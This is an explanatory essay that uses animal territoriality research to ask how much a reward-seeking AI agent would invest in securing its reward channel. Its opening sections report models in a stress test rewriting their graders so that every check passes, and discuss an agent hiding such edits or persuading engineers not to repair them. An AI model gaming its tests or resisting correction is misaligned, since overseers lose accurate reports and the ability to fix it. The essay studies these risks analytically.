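# When securing a reward source is worth its cost for bounded and unbounded agents

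## The question and the terms

Resource defence is behaviour that keeps rivals away from something an animal needs, most often food. The golden-winged sunbird, a 15-gram nectar feeder, sometimes defends flowers. In *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, Gill and Wolf (1979) marked flowers in Kenya's Rift Valley, logged every visitor over four-hour mornings, and calculated how much nectar each bird lost to the others. Males that guarded a patch lost about 8%, while those at unguarded flowers lost at least 36%, enough to raise the feeding time they needed from 15% of daylight hours to 25%. The two sets of figures come mostly from different years, so guarding may not explain the whole gap. Chasing rivals also burns energy, and in 1975 the sunbirds mostly left their flowers undefended. According to Gill and Wolf, a territory is worthwhile only when better feeding makes up for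 the energy used in aggression, a condition ecologists call economic defendability.

AI systems that learn from a score can meet a version of the same problem. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models on programming exercises. An answer earned half a point if it compiled and three more if it passed every test. The models were also allowed to edit the function that ran the tests, though Wu and Tang never prompted them to do so. Both tried this almost at once and mostly failed, because their own programs could not pass the new tests they wrote. They went back to solving the exercises but earned little because the exercises were hard. After about 25 training steps, they returned to editing the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always counted as a pass. On easier exercises, the model that was better at programming kept solving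 them honestly. Wu and Tang built the setup as a stress test and do not present it as how companies normally configure coding systems.

Those models captured their grader but never had to keep control of it, because nobody tried to restore the tests. If somebody did, the system might be able to resist, for example by hiding the edit or talking the engineers out of a repair. Resisting would take effort and risk discovery, so the system would face roughly the same choice as the sunbird about whether to defend its source of reward.

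The *reward channel* is everything between events in the world and the reward number the agent receives, including sensors, graders, code, and the people who run them. *Securing* it means spending time or resources, or taking risks, to lower the chance that someone or something cuts it off, alters it or takes it over. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a near-equivalent term, "reward process", and distinguishes the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent observes. An agent would be securing the observed reward, however badly it matches the intended one.

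How much would a very capable agent put into securing its reward? Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied its designers. No observation can refute that conclusion, and an agent that adopts it has reason to take over the sending. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news article about the paper, Cohen goes further and says that the agent can always put more energy into "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors", and always will. According to the article, this extends to guarding against the remote chance of a comet strike. The article also says that the conclusion depends on several assumptions about agents that do not yet exist.

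An ecologist would ask what the agent gives up by using the extra energy. A sunbird could always chase intruders harder too, but it doesn't. For both the bird and the machine, the question is when protection is worth its cost, and how much of it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the *agent*, learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action, then receives a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some step onward. Because chance affects what happens, one policy can lead to many different returns, so the goal is to maximize the *expected return*, the average of all possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

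Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts this confusion first in its list of practical pitfalls. Reward is what an agent receives now, while value is the expected return from now on. A sunbird that stops feeding to chase an intruder gets no nectar during the chase, but the chase may still be the most valuable thing it does all morning. Securing a reward source generally requires a sacrifice now, and any benefit comes later, so the weight an agent gives to later rewards matters a great deal.

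That weight is the *discount factor*, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 by which the value of reward shrinks for each step of delay. The discounted return is

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at the current step, $r_1$ the reward at the next one, and so on. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must cross some space to reach a rewarding object: with γ = 0 it has no reason to set out. It would have no reason to guard anything either. At γ = 0.99, a point of reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

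If reward never exceeds 1 per step, the discounted return has a ceiling even when the future never ends. The best possible case is a reward of 1 at every step, which gives $S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. Multiply by γ and the result is the same series without its first term, so $\gamma S = S - 1$, and therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The ceiling is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99, and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that if every reward has magnitude at most $R_{\max}$, then the value of any state under any fixed policy is at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

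The *horizon* is how far ahead the agent counts reward. It may be one episode (a single game or programming exercise), a fixed span, or an endless future. Discounting by itself produces something like a horizon. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual rule of thumb that an agent looks ahead about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This rule is loose, since the steps beyond the 100th still carry about 37% of the total weight. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines the effective horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to include all but a small chosen fraction ε of the weight. For ε = 5% and γ = 0.99, that is about 300 steps.

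Engineers often choose γ for convenience, because an infinite sum of rewards may not be finite without it. Their choice need not reflect a view about how much the future matters, but it still determines how much future reward counts in the objective, and so how much an agent that really pursued that objective would give up to protect future reward.

A *reward maximizer* is an agent that chooses actions for the reward it expects to receive, whatever the reward was meant to stand for. Everitt and colleagues call any agent that optimizes a reward signal a reinforcement learning agent. But the term also covers systems that learned through reward, and those need not be reward maximizers. Training strengthens whatever behaviour happened to earn reward, so the resulting system may have habits or aims that only coincided with reward during training. If a system does seek reward, the models here give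 some indication of the resources it would use to protect the source. Whether any trained system seeks reward is a separate, empirical question.

### Marginal benefit and marginal cost

Suppose a reward channel delivers 100 points if the agent keeps it and nothing if the agent loses it. Without securing, there is a single 20% chance of loss. Each unit of securing subtracts 2 points and halves the remaining chance of loss.

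| Units of securing | Chance of loss | Points saved by the latest unit | Cost of the latest unit | Expected points after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | – | 80 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| 2 | 5% | 5 | 2 | 91 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5 | 2 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.25 | 2 | 90.75 |

The *marginal benefit* is what the next unit adds, and the *marginal cost* is what it uses up. The third unit saves 2.5 points on average and uses 2, so the agent acquires it. The fourth would save 1.25 points on average and still use 2, so the agent stops at three and accepts a 2.5% chance of losing everything.

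Four units would still leave the agent far better off than none, with 90.75 points rather than 80. So an argument can show that an agent has reason to protect its reward channel without showing that it has reason to protect it a little more than it already does. Cohen's fortress follows only if the agent has reason to add more protection at every level.

If the stake rises tenfold, to 1,000 points, the same agent buys six units of securing, only twice as many as before. The increase is this small because of the halving assumption, and other assumptions about how risk falls with effort would give different numbers.

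The cost of securing a reward source is what the agent gives up by not putting the same time or energy to its next-best use. In *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds*, Rousseu, Charette and Bélisle (2014) write that where food is extremely abundant, an aggressive bird may waste energy that it could put into feeding or resting. An agent might have no such alternative. If it already receives the highest possible reward at every step and can use spare energy only to reduce risk, the marginal cost of doing so is zero. Every further reduction in risk is then worthwhile, so the agent keeps adding defenses.

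### Three meanings of "bounded"

Whether the agent ever stops having a reason to spend more resources on securing its reward source also depends on whether its objective is bounded. People use "bounded" in at least three senses.

One kind of bound is a cap on reward per step, such as the maximum of 3.5 points per exercise in Wu and Tang's scoring. This cap does not limit the total reward over time. With an endless future and no discounting (γ = 1), an agent that can earn at most 1 point per step may have 10 points after ten steps and a million after a million steps, and its total can eventually exceed any number. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, identifies this as the difficulty with endless problems, since the total can grow without limit unless the problem's definition prevents it. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward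 MDPs* (2025) deals with this setting, and although it limits reward per step, its analysis requires a separate assumption that total value is finite.

A ceiling on total value is a stronger property, and from here on a *bounded objective* means one with such a ceiling. An *unbounded objective* is one whose total can exceed any figure. A cap per step gives a ceiling when combined with either discounting, as the sum above showed, or a fixed final step. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, drop discounting and instead require that the environment never give more than 1 in total reward. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks mention planning problems in which the agent can collect the reward for reaching its goal only once and every action reduces the total, which also gives a ceiling.

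An agent can fully meet some needs. Gill and Wolf calculate how long a sunbird must feed to balance its energy budget over 24 hours. A bird may store a surplus, but in the simplest version of the model, more nectar adds nothing that day once the bird has met its requirement. In contrast, Stanford University's *Optimally Foraging Hummers* describes rufous hummingbirds on a 2,000-mile migration that adjusted their feeding territories until they were gaining as much weight each day as they could. More was better for these birds, and no set amount counted as enough.

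A bound on an agent's total reward doesn't imply that the agent has a need it can fully meet. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted sum reaches about 63 after 100 steps and 99.3 after 500, but it never reaches 100. The agent always gains something by keeping the channel open a little longer, though the gain soon becomes tiny. Conversely, an agent can have a need it can fully meet and still have an unbounded objective. A sunbird with a fixed daily requirement can meet it in full each day, but if its days never end and all count equally, there is no limit to the number of good days ahead of it.

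Economists use the term "bounded rationality" when limits on memory, information or calculation restrict what a decision-maker can work out. This is separate from whether the agent's objective is bounded, since both weak and strong reasoners can have either kind of objective. A weak reasoner can also still stop at the right margin. In the hummingbird study, the biologists Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon replaced each bird's usual perch with one mounted on a sensitive scale, which weighed the bird whenever it landed. The birds had found their best territory size by trial and error, enlarging or shrinking the territory until their weight gain peaked.

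## When an animal defends a food source and when it does not

Hummingbirds can find the best size for a territory by trial and error, but many animals hold no feeding territory at all. *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (Brown, 1964) proposed the theory that ecologists still use to explain why. Ornithologists had long argued about what territories are for, but Brown thought this question was too general. Some birds defend a whole feeding area, while others defend only a nest or a patch of ground where males display to females, so Brown thought a useful theory had to explain why each species defends what it does.

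In Brown's theory, natural selection favours defending a resource only if two conditions are met. First, animals must compete for the resource, which in Brown's sense means that there is less of it than would be best for the number of animals using it. Second, the resource must be economically defendable, taking into account the time, energy and opportunities lost to defence and the risk of injury.

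Brandt's cormorant, which nests on islands and cliffs along the Pacific coast of North America, does not defend a feeding area because it takes all its food from the sea, where keeping other birds out is impractical or impossible. Brown concludes that a feeding territory could not evolve there "no matter how intense competition for food might be". The cormorant does defend a few feet of ground around its nest, because good nesting space is often scarce and a small patch is easy to guard.

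Male sage grouse do not defend food, which Brown attributes to a lack of competition for it. He relied on a field study by Patterson, who saw no sign that grouse competed for food, water or cover once the breeding season had begun, and thought that predators were probably the main killers of the young. A male might be able to drive other grouse off a feeding area, but his chicks would eat no better. They might well do worse, since chicks survive by keeping still and blending in, and a fighting male would attract predators. Brown calls this food supply "physically but not economically defendable". The males fight over small display grounds instead, where the dominant ones obtained 74% of 174 observed matings.

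In this theory, only the costs and benefits to the individual defender count. The zoologist Wynne-Edwards had proposed in 1962 that territories evolved because they keep populations from growing too large. Brown replied that if birds that defend nothing share that benefit equally, it does not help the genes behind territorial behaviour spread. Losses to a territory owner's neighbours don't count against defence either, unless the neighbours respond in a way that harms the owner.

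An animal may also defend only part of the area it uses. Sells and Mitchell (2020), who still use Brown's concept in *The economics of territory selection*, point out that gray wolves and African lions can hold most or all of their range, while Hawaiian honeycreepers defend only part of theirs.

### The sunbird's energy budget

Gill and Wolf quantified the theory in *Economics of Feeding Territoriality in the Golden-Winged Sunbird* (1975), which became a textbook example. Frank Gill later told Hari Sridhar, in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (2020), that Brown's papers were "seminal". Sunbirds suit this kind of calculation because they store little energy and may starve if they cannot feed for a day.

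College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of course notes, goes through the calculation. A sunbird uses about 13,000 calories a day, nearly half of them while asleep. (These are small calories, a thousandth of the unit on food labels.) Sitting uses 400 calories an hour. Foraging uses about 1,000, and defence, which is mostly flying, uses 3,000. A microlitre of nectar provides 0.7 calories, and the bird spends about 1.5 seconds on each flower. If each flower holds $V$ microlitres on average, the foraging time needed per day is

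$$T = \frac{13{,}000}{0.7\,V} \times 1.5 \text{ seconds} \approx \frac{7.74}{V} \text{ hours}.$$

At 2 microlitres per flower, the bird must forage for 3.87 hours and make more than 9,000 flower visits. At 3 microlitres it needs 2.58 hours.

Suppose that defending a patch raises the average nectar per flower from 2 microlitres to 3, because fewer rivals drain the flowers between the owner's visits. The owner then saves about 1.3 hours of foraging. Sitting uses 600 fewer calories an hour than foraging, so the owner saves about 780 calories if it sits during that time. Defence uses 2,600 more calories an hour than sitting, so the saving covers 18 minutes of defence. Sunbirds actually spent about 17 minutes a day defending a typical territory, which used 728 more calories than sitting. The owner's net saving is 52 calories, or 0.4% of its daily budget.

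The margin is so thin that small choices in the arithmetic change the result. Another calculation in the same notes counts the full 3,000 calories an hour for defence, as if a bird that wasn't chasing would use no energy. Seventeen minutes of defence then uses about 840 calories, and the territory leaves the bird with a small net energy loss. Comparing defence with sitting is the better method, since the bird uses energy to stay alive either way. But Gill and Wolf had to estimate the hourly rates, taking the resting rate from a closely related species and the rate for flight from an equation derived for other birds. If chasing required 10% more extra energy above the resting rate than they assumed, defence would no longer give the bird a net energy gain.

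So the match between 17 minutes and 18 is weaker evidence than it looks, and it also depends on assuming that nectar rises from exactly 2 microlitres to 3. The benefit of defence shrinks as undefended flowers get richer, and this result is more dependable because it follows from the formula for foraging time, whatever the exact rates are.

| Nectar per flower without defence (µl) | Nectar per flower with defence (µl) | Foraging time saved per day | Defence time the saving pays for |
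|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 hours | 54 minutes |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 hours | 18 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 hours | 9 minutes |

Increasing the nectar in each flower from 4 microlitres to 6 adds twice as much as increasing it from 2 to 3, but the foraging time it saves offsets only half as much defence. A bird that already gets 4 microlitres per flower forages for less than two hours a day, so it has little time left to save. At about 6.4 microlitres, it needs only 1.2 hours. Even if defence cut that to zero, the saving would only just offset 17 minutes of chasing. Above that level, the saving cannot make up for the usual amount of defence, however full the defended flowers are.

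Rich flowers may also attract more rivals. Ecologists use *intruder pressure* to mean how often and how hard others try to take or use a defended resource. According to College of the Holy Cross, a crowd of intruders can make the cost of defending a rich patch very high while the benefit falls.

In their 1979 paper, Gill and Wolf compared the model with a later season. In 1975, a fairly wet year, male sunbirds obtained 2.7 microlitres per flower without defending anything. According to the model, a defended patch had to yield 4.0 microlitres per flower to be worth holding if the owner spent 2% of its time on defence, and 5.5 if it spent 3%. The flowers would have yielded about 4.4 with no rivals, leaving an owner about 4.0 after the usual 8% loss to intruders. Defence would therefore have roughly broken even at 2% and lost energy at 3%, and the birds mostly did not defend flowers. On the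 occasional days when undefended flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, defence should have been more attractive, and Gill and Wolf did see some territories. They made the comparison after the season, but the birds' behaviour could easily have contradicted the model.

### The lower and upper thresholds

Animals also give up territories when food is too scarce. Gill and Wolf recorded territory owners' lowest nectar intakes, below 2 microlitres per flower, just before the birds abandoned their territories. At that intake, an owner spends energy on defence and still has to forage for about four hours a day or more.

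Carpenter and MacMillen (1975), in *Threshold model of feeding territoriality*, predicted that a nectar-feeding bird should defend a patch only when the patch's food production is between a lower and an upper threshold. Their 1976 paper in *Science* made the model widely known.

A simplified version shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose a bird needs $E$ calories a day for everything except defence, and defence costs $T$ more. A patch of flowers produces $P$ calories a day. The bird gets a fraction $u$ of this if it leaves the patch undefended and a larger fraction $d$ if it defends it. An owner can live off the patch if $dP$ is at least $E + T$. A bird that doesn't defend can live off it if $uP$ is at least $E$. Defence is therefore both affordable and necessary when

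$$\frac{E+T}{d} \le P < \frac{E}{u}.$$

Suppose a bird needs 12,000 calories a day and would use another 1,000 on defence. It gets 60% of the nectar without defending and 90% with it. The lower threshold for defence is then about 14,400 calories of nectar a day. Below that, the bird would go hungry even if it defended the nectar, so it should look for food elsewhere. The upper threshold is 20,000. Above that, the bird meets its needs even when rivals take 40% of the nectar, so chasing them off would waste energy.

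Intruder pressure moves both thresholds. If more rivals cut the undefended share from 60% to 40%, the upper threshold rises to 30,000 calories, and defence becomes worthwhile on richer patches than before. But more rivals also mean more chasing, which raises the lower threshold. If defence used 6,000 calories and the undefended share were still 60%, both thresholds would be 20,000 and defence would not be worthwhile at any level of food. More competition can therefore make an animal more or less likely to defend its food, depending on whether it mainly increases the food lost by sharing or the energy used in chasing.

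Carpenter and MacMillen tested their model on Hawaiian honeycreepers by comparing the energy that flowers produced over 24 hours with the energy budgets of territorial and nonterritorial birds. The results supported the model. They also found that nectar production influenced whether birds established territories more than intruder pressure or the distribution of flowers did.

Competitors and the layout of food can matter more in other species. *Population density resource patterning and territoriality* (1981) describes an aquarium experiment in which male pygmy sunfish held territories at every population density when their prey sat in a predictable clump. When the prey were scattered, males held territories only at intermediate density, and swam freely around the tank at low and high densities. A simple explanation would be that scattered prey take more effort to guard, so defence is worthwhile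 only when there are enough rivals to cause real losses and few enough to chase away. This doesn't contradict the honeycreeper result, because which factor matters most in a given study depends partly on which one varies most there.

The thresholds are also unlikely to be sharp in a real population, since some animals fight or feed better than others. In *Effect of food abundance on aggressiveness and territory size*, a study of young rainbow trout, Toobaie and Grant (2013) state a more gradual version of the prediction, in which defence is most intense at intermediate food abundance.

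The upper threshold exists only because the bird in this model can fully meet its need for food. A hummingbird fattening for migration would not have the same reason to stop defending a food source.

### Territories that food does not explain

Powers and McKee (1994), in *The Effect of Food Availability on Time*, studied male blue-throated hummingbirds that defended feeders. When the feeders held unlimited food, the owners chased only 11% of intruding black-chinned hummingbirds, a much smaller species. When Powers and McKee restricted the food to an amount that could support at most 1.4 blue-throated hummingbirds, the owners chased 48% of these intruders. We would expect this from the upper threshold, because a small intruder doesn't reduce the owner's supply when food is unlimited.

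The owners treated intruders of their own species differently, chasing 81% of them when food was unlimited and 80% when it was restricted. The owners took in 114 kilojoules a day with unlimited food and 64 with restricted food. Powers and McKee attribute most of the difference to chases against their own species, which were more frequent when food was plentiful. The difference of 50 kilojoules, or about 12,000 calories, is nearly as much energy as a sunbird uses in a whole day. If the birds were guarding only food, they put the most energy into defence when they had the least reason to. Powers and McKee suggest that the chases also serve some social function connected with mating.

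In *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds* (1987), Armstrong found stronger evidence against a purely energetic account. He studied males in a meadow in British Columbia, sampling nectar on and off their territories several times a day to calculate the energy returns. In May the only nectar in the area came from squaw currant bushes, and the flowers on the territories held less of it than those on undefended ground nearby. In June the flowers on the territories were so poor that a bird would have used more energy hovering at them than it gained. The males fed on the slope above the meadow instead, and came back with their bills coated in the orange pollen of Indian paintbrush, which hardly grew in the meadow.

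Armstrong then cut off the food in mid-May 1985 by covering every currant bush on two of the six territories with plastic sheeting. The two owners did not leave their territories, expand or shift them to take in other bushes, or challenge their neighbours, although an energy-based model would predict one of these responses. Foraging on their own territories fell from 9% of their time to zero, and their time away rose from 3.3% to 14.5%, but they still spent about 2% of their time displaying and chasing, as before. One of them fed regularly on undefended bushes within 25 metres of his territory and never moved his boundary to include them.

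Both males kept defending their territories for the 15 days that the bushes were covered, and then for about 25 more days in June, when the territories had no worthwhile nectar anyway. Habit seems unlikely to explain such a long defense. Armstrong cites an earlier experiment in which nonbreeding Anna's hummingbirds never defended a site for more than two days after the feeder disappeared, even if they had held it for weeks. The calliope males also weren't simply returning to sites that had been good in other years. Only three of the six had held the same territory at any time in 1984, and the flowers had been much the same in all three years of the study.

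Armstrong thinks the males were probably defending places to court females. The meadow lay next to the trees where females nested, and it had a few tall perches where a male could watch for females and be seen by them. A shortage of good flowers may even have helped by attracting fewer rival males. Armstrong saw 18 courtship encounters, 5 of them in June when the territories had almost no nectar. Two of the other 13 took place on the territories with covered bushes, about as many as expected if nectar made no difference. These numbers are small, and Armstrong didn't measure how many offspring each male fathered, so the courtship explanation is plausible but unproven. The evidence that nectar wasn't the reason is much better, although it comes from one meadow and only two males had their food removed. Armstrong also says that other males may choose their sites for nectar, and accepts that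 energy explains the territories hummingbirds hold after the breeding season.

Defenders of the economic approach have a good reply to Armstrong, because Brown never limited the benefits of a territory to food. Brown also counted mates, nests, mating places and the opportunity to breed as things worth defending. Where food is plentiful but birds are crowded, as with bay-breasted warblers during outbreaks of spruce budworm, Brown suggested that owners may gain mainly by keeping less aggressive birds from breeding at all. On this view, the calliope males were making an economic decision about something other than nectar.

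This reply could make the theory impossible to disprove, because a researcher could add a new benefit whenever an animal defends something that doesn't seem worth defending. Brown's requirement that researchers show, for each species, what is in short supply and why defending it is economical reduces this risk. Gill and Wolf's claim about sunbirds could be proved wrong because they named the benefit and calculated how large it had to be. Nobody had done the same for courtship in calliope hummingbirds.

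Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared published accounts of four Bushman groups, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, and found that the most territorial groups lived where resources were sparsest and most variable. Ecologists had generally expected to find territories where resources are abundant and predictable, since a rich and reliable patch is worth the effort of guarding it.

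Cashdan replies that the economic theory still holds but that people can control access in ways other animals can't. A bird has to see each intruder and chase it. People can agree, for instance, that visitors must ask before they use a water source, and if most visitors do ask, the owners need not patrol a boundary. Guarding sparse food spread over a large area by chasing intruders would take far more effort than the food is worth, but protecting it with a rule may take little. The effort of defence therefore depends on the means available as well as on the resource, and a defender whose means take less effort can benefit from holding a resource that a bird would have to give up. This also matters for AI systems, whose means of keeping others out would differ from both a bird's and a forager's.

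Ease of defence explains how defending poor land could be worthwhile, but not why people would defend it more than rich land. That requires scarcity to raise the benefit of defence as well. Under Brown's theory it would, because competition is stronger where resources are scarcer. Another possibility, from the threshold model, is that the less territorial groups were above the upper threshold and had enough food to share. According to Cashdan, the findings fit cost-benefit theory only after accounting for the different means of defence and other factors. The four groups provide only a weak test of this extended theory, especially because they were also the evidence that it needed extending.

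## How much animals defend when needs are fixed or open-ended

Ecologists usually measure how much food an animal defends by the size of its territory, because a larger territory supplies more food but takes more patrolling and chasing. In *Behavior, Energy and Fitness*, Arnold (1988) compares two curves, one for the energy the owner gains and one for the energy it spends. As territory size increases, the energy gained rises quickly and then levels off, because an owner can process only so much food. The energy spent keeps rising and may rise more steeply. The best territory size is where the energy gained exceeds the energy spent by the most.

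If $B(A)$ is the energy an owner gets from a territory of area $A$ and $C(A)$ is the energy it uses to defend it, the net gain $B(A) - C(A)$ is greatest where

$$B'(A) = C'(A),$$

which means that the two curves have the same slope. This is the earlier rule about marginal benefit and marginal cost, applied to land.

As Arnold stresses, predicting an actual territory size requires measuring both curves, but predicting the direction of a change is easier. If rivals make every square metre harder to defend, the cost curve steepens, the two curves' slopes match at a smaller area, and the territory should shrink. This prediction assumes that the animal always gains from more energy, which is not true of all animals.

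### Two kinds of forager

In 1971, the ecologist Thomas Schoener distinguished two kinds of forager, which Prescott and Middleton (1988) summarize in *Feeding-Time Minimization and the Territorial Behavior of the Willow Flycatcher*. A *time minimizer* produces a fixed number of young, so it gains nothing by foraging beyond its needs and does better to finish early and use the time for something else. An *energy maximizer* can turn extra food into extra offspring.

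In *Food Production and Competitor Density as the Determinants of Feeding Territory Size* (1980), Mark Hixon predicted that time minimizers, whose energy needs are fixed, and energy maximizers, whose needs are open-ended, would both shrink their territories as the land produced more food. When competitors increased, however, time minimizers would enlarge their territories and energy maximizers would shrink theirs.

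Suppose a time-minimizing bird needs 12 units of energy a day, not counting defence. Each plot of its land produces 4 units of food energy and takes 1 unit to defend. That leaves 3 units per plot, so the bird needs four plots. If each plot produced 8 units, it would leave 7, and the bird could live on fewer than two plots.

Now suppose that rivals double the energy needed to defend a plot, from 1 unit to 2. Each plot then leaves only 2 units, and since the bird can get more energy only by holding more land, it has to expand to six plots. If rivals instead slip in and feed, cutting the food on each plot from 4 units to 3 while defence still uses 1, the bird again needs six plots.

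An energy maximizer on the same land gains from each extra unit of food, but it gains less each time as its gut fills. Say that the gain falls steadily from 1 unit of energy for the first unit of food to nothing at the 32nd. If the bird holds $A$ plots with $f$ units of food on each, the marginal benefit of more land is

$$f\left(1 - \frac{fA}{32}\right) \text{ units per plot.}$$

With 4 units of food per plot, the marginal energy gain from holding $A$ plots is $4 - A/2$. If defending each plot takes 1 unit of energy, the energy maximizer stops at six plots, where the gain equals the energy spent on defence. If rivals raise that to 2 units, it stops at four, because any further land would take more energy than it adds. It then eats less, which a bird with a fixed need can't do. If the food on each plot doubles to 8 units and defence still takes 1, the energy maximizer shrinks its territory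 to 3.5 plots, because its gut fills up on less land.

| Energy to defend one plot | Time minimizer: plots held | Time minimizer: total used on defence | Energy maximizer: plots held | Energy maximizer: total used on defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | no number is enough | – | 0 | 0 |

At low pressure the time minimizer uses less energy on defence than the energy maximizer, but when each plot takes 3 units to defend, it uses six times as much. A real bird would give up sooner than the time minimizer in this example, since it would run out of daylight or be unable to eat 48 units of food a day. Still, the example shows that a fixed need can limit how much food an animal wants without limiting how much energy it will use to get it.

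### How far the predictions depend on the curves

Hixon's prediction that energy maximizers shrink their territories when food is plentiful is less secure than his prediction about competitors. In *Food Density and Territory Size* (1980), Ebersole argued that animals that gain from more food need not shrink their territories. Richer land fills the animal sooner, but it also makes each plot more worth defending, and either effect can be stronger.

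In the example, richer land can make the territory grow or shrink. When defence takes 1 unit per plot, raising the food on each plot from 1.25 units to 2 makes the energy maximizer expand from about five plots to eight. Above 2 units, the territory shrinks, to six plots at 4 units of food per plot and 3.5 plots at 8. If the bird's gut never filled, richer land would always favour a larger territory, and only the growing effort of defending distant ground would stop the expansion.

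Schoener compared the competing models in *Simple Models of Optimal Feeding-Territory Size* (1983) and found that many of their predictions depended on the exact shapes of the cost and benefit curves. Models of energy maximizers had often contradicted each other. According to Prescott and Middleton, Schoener and Hixon agreed that for time minimizers, territory size, feeding time and defence time should all fall with more food and rise with more competitors.

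Even that agreement depends on how a model represents competition. In the simulations by Sells and Mitchell, each animal has a fixed food requirement. It adds patches of land in order of their value after subtracting the costs of travel, competition and predators, and stops when it has enough. If a neighbour's claim makes a patch uneconomical, the animal redraws its territory. Across 8,100 runs, territories shrank as food became more abundant, as Hixon would expect, but they also shrank as the population grew denser.

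In the model, an animal's territory includes the corridors it uses to reach good patches. Neighbours may therefore shrink a territory by making distant patches not worth the trip, though this is only one possible explanation. In the same simulations, weak competitors, which face a larger penalty for entering a neighbour's land, generally needed larger territories than strong ones to collect enough food, a finding closer to Hixon's result.

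### Hummingbirds that grow as fast as they can

Migrating rufous hummingbirds should be energy maximizers. They arrive at a stopover weighing about 3.3 grams and gain 1.2 to 2.3 grams in roughly a week. When Carpenter, Paton and Hixon weighed them on their perches in 1983, four of the five birds settled on the territory size that gave them the fastest weight gain. This evidence is unusually direct because the biologists measured weight gain, which the birds were supposed to be maximizing, but five birds is a small sample.

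The result also makes the two kinds of forager harder to tell apart. If a hummingbird needs a certain amount of fat before it can leave, and does better by leaving early, its need over the whole stop is fixed, but it would still gain weight as fast as possible each day. The same bird can therefore look like an energy maximizer over a day and a time minimizer over the week.

In another experiment, Hixon and his colleagues covered half the flowers in birds' territories with cloth. The owners expanded their territories, which, according to Stanford University, means the birds could somehow assess how much nectar they controlled. But Hixon had predicted expansion for both kinds of forager, so the result doesn't show which kind these birds were. The owners also had undefended ground next to them to expand into, and the time they spent on defence did not change.

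Changing the number of competitors is a better test, because Hixon predicts opposite responses from the two kinds of forager. *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size* (Eberhard and Ewald, 1994) reviews several such experiments. Black-chinned hummingbirds shrank their territories when researchers increased the number of intruders and kept the food supply constant. Two species of reef fish also shrank their territories when competitors increased, and did not respond to changes in food. These results fit the predictions for energy maximizers.

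### Sanderlings and the cost of rich ground

More food often brings more competitors, so their effects are easy to confuse in a field study. Sanderlings are small shorebirds, and in winter some defend strips of beach while others roam in flocks. In *Territory Size in Wintering Sanderlings*, Myers, Connors and Pitelka (1979) mapped 21 territories on a beach at Bodega Bay, California, over three days in February 1977. They also counted the roaming birds and dug up sand to count the small crustaceans that sanderlings eat.

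Territories were shorter where prey was denser, as many earlier studies of other animals had found. The usual explanation was that an owner needs less ground where prey is dense. But the roaming birds that intruded on territories also gathered where prey was dense. Myers and colleagues used partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things vary together when a third is held constant. The correlation between prey density and short territories fell from 0.43 to −0.03 when they held the number of intruders constant. The correlation between intruders and short territories was still 0.64 with prey density held constant.

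The birds' behavior makes this plausible. Owners quickly chased off one or a few intruders. When a flock of five to more than eighty birds landed, the owner often gave up after a few minutes of frantic chasing and fed among them. Where flocks returned daily, owners eventually abandoned their territories.

A year later, storms opened up a rich mudflat nearby, and most of the roaming birds went there to feed. Myers and colleagues counted 0.5 intruders per 50 metres on a second beach, compared with 11.5 on the first beach the year before. Prey density was about the same, yet territories averaged 82 metres on the second beach and 41 on the first. The beaches may have differed in other ways, but if prey density alone set territory size, the territories should have been about the same length.

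Myers and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and Eberhard and Ewald suggest how it could mislead. If owners shortened their territories in direct response to food, and intruders used crowded territories as a sign of good feeding, the statistics could look much the same. Only an experiment could separate the two explanations.

Eberhard and Ewald ran an experiment on Anna's hummingbirds in California. They set up 11 pairs of patches, each with 20 artificial flowers that released sugar water on a timer. At first each patch supplied two to three times what an owner needed in a day. On the third day they cut the supply to one patch in each pair. They measured the size of a territory by how far from its centre the owner began its chases.

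While every patch was rich, the sanderling pattern held. Territories were smaller where there were more intruders (a correlation of −0.69), and food had no clear effect of its own. Once some patches were poor, neither food nor intruders explained territory size across the whole group. When Eberhard and Ewald separated the busy patches from the quiet ones, they found that more food went with smaller territories on busy patches. On quiet patches, more food tended to go with larger territories. That trend was too weak to be reliable by itself, but the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. The groups had only 10 and 11 territories, so this finding needs repeating.

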